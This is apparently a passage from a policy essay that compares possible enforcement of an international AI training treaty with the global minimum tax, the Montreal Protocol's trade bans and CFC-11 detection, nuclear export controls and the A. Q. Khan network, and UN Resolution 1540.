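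Michel thinks the exemption has done little damage, partly because American groups already paid an American minimum tax. He may be right about revenue. But the United States could use its control over chips to demand a similar exemption from an AI treaty, and offer in return to regulate its developers under American rules that it considered equivalent. Other members might reasonably accept this if foreign inspectors could check American data centres, but without inspections they would have to rely on the American government's assurances.

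### Why a backstop for training is harder

The minimum tax works without every country joining because other countries can collect what a haven doesn't. If a haven taxes a 2026 profit below the minimum rate, Germany can collect the difference later, and the late payment is worth as much. A fine can't undo a forbidden training run in the same way, because the developer still has the finished model.

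The haven's incentives would also be different. A tax haven that adopts the top-up collects the 10 that would otherwise go to another country, while a government that stops a training run collects nothing and loses a paying tenant. Treaty members could offset this loss by offering chips or money to hosts that enforce the limit, but the tax rules reward havens without anyone having to fund the reward.

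The minimum tax's fixed order of responsibility would still be worth copying, with deadlines in days. MIRI's draft doesn't require any particular member to act against a training run in a non-party. A stronger treaty could give the host three days to stop the run, then require the parent company's home government to order the company to stop, and three days later require every member to cut off the developer's cloud accounts, payments and supplies. In a hundred-day run, that would leave about 94 days for the measures to work. But a developer with its own chips in the haven and no business in member countries could keep training.

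## Trade bans against outsiders: the ozone treaty and nuclear export controls

The global minimum tax takes away most of what a haven gains by staying out. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, went further and penalized countries for staying out by banning its members from trading certain goods with them. Every country eventually joined. Draft AI treaties have borrowed from it and from the nuclear treaties, which have had more trouble with outsiders.

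The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. CFCs are cheap, non-toxic gases that companies put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. American companies alone sold more than $500 million worth in 1987, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), and goods and services worth another $28 billion a year depended on them.

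The original treaty required members to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. At later meetings, members agreed to phase them out completely, by the end of 1995 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

### What Article 4 banned

*Article 4* of the ozone treaty, published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from non-parties starting on 1 January 1990, and exports to non-parties starting on 1 January 1993. Members also agreed to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing those products from non-parties. They promised to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-parties and to give no new subsidies or loans for exporting CFC factories to them.

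The export rule was weaker at first. In the 1987 text, which UNEP also publishes, only developing-country members had to stop exporting to outsiders. Rich members faced an accounting rule instead. The treaty defines a country's consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a country made 100,000 tonnes of CFCs, imported none and sold 20,000 to a non-party. Before 1993 its consumption counted as 80,000 tonnes. From 1993 it could no longer subtract sales to non-parties, so its consumption counted as 100,000. If its limit was 90,000, it had to make less or persuade its customer to join the treaty. The OECD explains that the rule was meant to encourage exporters to persuade non-parties to join.

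Members of the ozone treaty considered banning trade in products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They never did, because experts found such a ban impracticable. Members of an AI treaty would have the same difficulty. They could block access to a haven's model, but they couldn't tell whether a foreign company had used it to design a drug or write a program.

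The ozone treaty lets members trade with a country that hasn't joined if a meeting of the members decides that the country fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to prove it. A committee of ten countries helped check these claims. Taiwan, which couldn't join because of its disputed status, cut its CFC use on the treaty's schedule, largely to avoid the trade bans. An AI treaty could easily copy this exemption by letting members supply chips to a country that admitted inspectors and obeyed the limit without signing.

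The other provision treats a member that hasn't accepted the controls on a particular chemical as an outsider for that chemical. A country that joined early therefore couldn't refuse every later addition and keep trading as before.

The treaty also lets its parties tighten existing limits quickly. A stricter schedule agreed at one of their meetings binds all of them six months later, without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Under similar rules, AI treaty members could lower the training threshold quickly as algorithms improved, but a new limit on inference would need ratification.

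### Why hesitant countries joined

By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, and in 2009 it became the first UN treaty that every country had ratified. In most environmental treaties, a country does best by staying out while others pay to solve the problem. The economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the trade ban reversed this incentive, and he gives the ban much of the credit for the Protocol's wide ratification.

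Suppose, for example, that there are 101 countries of equal size, and that a country outside the treaty saves $50 million a year by continuing to use CFCs. Members don't trade the listed goods with non-members, and each trading partner lost this way costs a country $1 million a year. Staying out then costs a country $1 million a year for each member, while joining costs it $1 million a year for each country still outside, plus the $50 million it would have saved.

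| Other countries that have joined | Yearly cost of staying out | Yearly cost of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $25 million | $125 million |
| 75 | $75 million | $75 million |
| 90 | $90 million | $60 million |

The tipping point is 75. Every country prefers to stay out below that number and to join above it, so either nearly all countries end up in the treaty or none do. To avoid starting with too few members, the drafters delayed the treaty from taking effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it.

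The threat was also believable because members gained from carrying it out. Without a trade ban, factories could have moved to a country outside the treaty and sold to members from there. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* makes the same point about relocating industries. The import ban took effect in 1990, when dozens of countries had still not joined, but no large economy stayed out long enough to suffer much from it. Barrett's claim that members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough, is therefore a little too strong.

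Some statistical evidence supports the theory. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used the dates on which countries ratified the Protocol to estimate how they influenced each other. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, report his finding that early members drew others in because of the trade restriction. However, his result depends on a model of how governments decide, and ratification dates don't show why governments ratified.

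Money was also an incentive to join the ozone treaty. China and India stayed out at first, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs of complying. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. China and India faced the trade ban and gained access to the fund at about the same time, so it is hard to say which persuaded them.

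Barrett calls the conditions for the ozone treaty unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to sell the substitutes. In October 1986, a year before the treaty, DuPont, the largest American producer, said it could have alternatives on the market within about five years, given the right incentives. Frontier AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell, since they already sell the weaker models they could offer instead.

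A trade ban can also fail. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea in a laboratory game where players could make free trade conditional on contributing to a shared good. Groups tried this more often when a single player could impose the condition on everyone, but they coordinated less successfully. When it took a majority large enough to pass the tipping point, groups tried it less often, but it worked better and left players better off overall. Barrett and Dannenberg also warn that countries hit by trade penalties may retaliate, and that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible. This supports the plan to begin an AI treaty with the United States and China together, since either could retaliate painfully if the other started alone.

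### Smuggling and secret production inside the treaty

The best-known evasions of the Protocol came from its own members. When rich countries ended most CFC production in 1995, people there still owned millions of refrigerators and car air conditioners that needed refilling. Developing countries could legally make CFCs until 2010, and factories in rich countries could keep making up to 15% of their old output, partly to supply developing countries. Legal CFCs therefore stayed cheap in some places while becoming scarce and expensive in others.

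Smugglers bought CFCs where they were cheap and often labelled them as recycled, because the treaty didn't count recycled gas as new production. Customs officers had trouble telling new gas from recycled. Much of the gas came from Russia, which had failed to stop production on time. Estimates from the mid-1990s put the illegal trade at around 20,000 tonnes a year, and officials in Miami ranked CFCs among the port's most valuable contraband, behind cocaine.

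Members responded in 1997 by agreeing to license all imports and exports, so that officials could compare one country's records with another's. Western governments also paid Russia to close its CFC factories, which it did by the end of 2000. The smuggling declined as people replaced worn-out equipment with models that used other gases.

A more serious violation came to light in 2018. Since 2006, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. The amount in the air should therefore have fallen faster and faster as less of it leaked from old foam. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues found that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012, and calculated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year (*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, 2018).

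The decline could have slowed without any new production, for example because of a change in the winds that carry CFC-11 to the upper atmosphere, where sunlight destroys it. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which suggested new emissions in the north. In air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Simulations suggested that changes in the winds could explain at most half of the apparent increase in emissions. Montzka and colleagues also considered old foam an unlikely source, because it would have had to release its gas at twice the earlier rate. They concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it.

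A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) narrowed down the source with measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. The researchers used weather data to work out where the polluted air had come from, as some of them explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The researchers couldn't locate the rest because much of the world is too far from a monitoring station.

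The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found supporting evidence on the ground in 2018, when its investigation revealed widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. The Chinese government increased its inspections but found only small amounts of production. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021).

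Article 4 did not apply to this violation because China had been a member since 1991. Members discovered the violation only because CFC-11 mixes into the atmosphere, where scientists in other countries can measure it without permission. Emissions had been rising for about five years before the increase was published. The extra emissions were less than 4% of the late-1980s peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year, so the ozone layer could survive the delay. In five years, a member that cheated on an AI treaty could complete eighteen consecutive 100-day training runs.

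### The nuclear treaty's outsiders

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets only five countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Sudan is also outside the treaty but has no nuclear programme.

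Members may sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to an outsider if the IAEA inspects what the buyer does with them. For many years, the inspections had to cover only the plant that used the imported goods, so a country could accept inspections at one reactor, learn from running it and build another in secret.

Some earlier export deals had required little of buyers. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules for their sales. In 1992, after inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for a secret weapons programme, the group extended its rules to goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. It also began to require most buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors.

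The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members, decides by consensus and can't legally force a member to obey. In 2008 it exempted India from the requirement to open every nuclear site to inspection. The United States had lobbied heavily for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner, partly as a counterweight to China. India placed its civilian reactors under inspection but kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China went on selling reactors to Pakistan, arguing that an older agreement allowed it.

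This exemption is much worse than the ozone treaty's. Taiwan avoided the CFC ban by following the same rules as members, while India was allowed nuclear trade even though it had built nuclear weapons, whose spread the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to prevent. Other governments could reasonably conclude that an outsider will get a deal if it waits long enough and becomes useful enough, and a Gulf state with a million AI chips and an American air base might hope for one.

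Export controls did slow some of these programmes. Pakistan decided to build a bomb in 1972 and probably couldn't have assembled one until the second half of the 1980s. But it built a worldwide purchasing network while evading the controls.

### A. Q. Khan's network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company that helped develop centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. He returned to Pakistan in late 1975 with stolen designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts. He then led Pakistan's enrichment programme and bought much of its equipment in Europe, often through intermediaries.

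From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates also used these contacts to sell to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya placed the most ambitious order, for a complete enrichment plant, and also received documents describing a bomb.

The network worked like a loose group of contractors. Khan provided the designs and his reputation, and businessmen from several countries, including Switzerland, Germany and South Africa, each arranged part of an order. Trading companies in Dubai received the goods and forwarded them, which hid the final customer from the manufacturers. One of Khan's closest partners, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. The factory's owners said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Brokers later sent AI chips through some of the same countries for similar reasons: busy ports, many trading companies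 and few questions about re-exports.

American and British intelligence agencies watched the network for several years before they exposed it. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship diverted to an Italian port, where officials found centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory on their way to Libya. The officials missed one container, which reached Libya the following March. Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programmes, and its records revealed much of the rest of the network. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

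The treaty's inspectors didn't find Khan's network. Libya, a member, had hidden its purchases from them, and Pakistan, an outsider, had never agreed to let them into Khan's laboratory. Khan's circle also sold what it had learned to make, outside the supplier countries' rules. An AI haven would find it very hard to supply chips this way, because a machine shop can make many centrifuge parts but not an advanced chip. The haven could, however, sell access to a trained model or hand over the weights.

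### A rule for every state

A treaty binds only its members, but the UN Charter obliges every UN member to carry out the Security Council's decisions. On 28 April 2004, nearly three months after Khan's confession, the Council used this power to adopt Resolution 1540 unanimously. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for it.

The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by people and groups not acting for a government to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also keep track of dangerous materials, guard them and control their export, transit and brokering. These duties apply even to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the resolution doesn't require India, Pakistan or Israel to give up their own weapons. Some governments objected that the Council should not make general laws for the world.

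States have carried it out slowly. They were supposed to report on their laws within six months, but two years later about a third hadn't. By 2022 more than 180 had reported at least once. A committee of Council members reviews the reports, but it has no inspectors and can't punish anyone, and having a law doesn't mean customs officers enforce it. Many poor countries lack specialists and have little reason to spend money controlling goods they don't make.

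The resolution still had some effect in the countries Khan's network had used. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007 and Malaysia passed one in 2010. Malaysia based its 2025 permit rule for AI chips on its 2010 law. Without that law, the government would have needed to write a new one first.

A similar resolution on AI could require every country to control its chip brokers and ban private companies from training above a limit. It would bind havens that refused to join a treaty, and it would suit AI better than nuclear weapons in one respect, because private companies do most frontier training. The resolution would have to go further than Resolution 1540 to cover training by governments. Russia, Britain and France, as well as the United States and China, would have to support it or abstain, because each can veto it. If states took as long to pass laws as they did after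 2004, most of the useful laws would come years too late.

### How well the comparisons fit AI

| | CFCs | Nuclear weapons technology | AI chips and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Many companies could make them | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled good, by Belfield's count | One to three at many steps |
| Visibility of violations | Emissions show up in the air, eventually | Tests are easy to detect, but secret plants can stay hidden for years | Large data centres are visible, but small ones and rented chips aren't |
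| How long goods stay useful | Equipment leaks and needs refilling | Material lasts for centuries or longer | Chips work for years, and better algorithms make them more useful |
| Violations that would matter | Thousands of tonnes a year for many years | A single bomb is dangerous, but the treaty has survived four outside states | Possibly one training run |

The biggest advantage a ban on AI chips would have over the older controls is the small number of suppliers. A small Chinese workshop could make CFC-11, and Khan could find several companies to supply most of the parts he needed, but making a frontier chip depends on a handful of factories in a few countries. If those countries agreed, they could enforce a ban on new chips better than members enforced the ozone treaty or nuclear export controls.

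The ban would also have to hurt countries enough to make them join. Article 4 worked because ordinary economies needed refrigerators and wanted to export them. A country with no large data centres might hardly notice a ban on AI chips, but it would also be a poor haven. A government that expects an enormous reward from building superintelligence would be harder to persuade. In the earlier example, staying out saved a country $50 million a year. If staying out were worth $150 million instead, the country would prefer to do so even after all 100 others had joined, when the ban would cost it $100 million. Members would then need much broader sanctions, which would cost them more and be less credible.

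The ban would also be weaker against a haven that already had chips. A country outside the ozone treaty needed new CFCs every year to run its factories and refill its equipment, whereas a haven could keep training on its old chips. Article 4 would therefore be a better model for preventing new havens than for closing existing ones.

Violations of an AI treaty would be harder to see from outside. Scientists can sample every country's emissions in the air at Mauna Loa, but AI training has no equivalent, so members would depend more on inspectors, sellers' records and informants. In Khan's case, intelligence agencies penetrated a network that inspectors had missed, but it took them years. They had enough time because Libya, which had begun buying from Khan in 1997, still had no working enrichment plant in late 2003, whereas a forbidden training run would give them only months.
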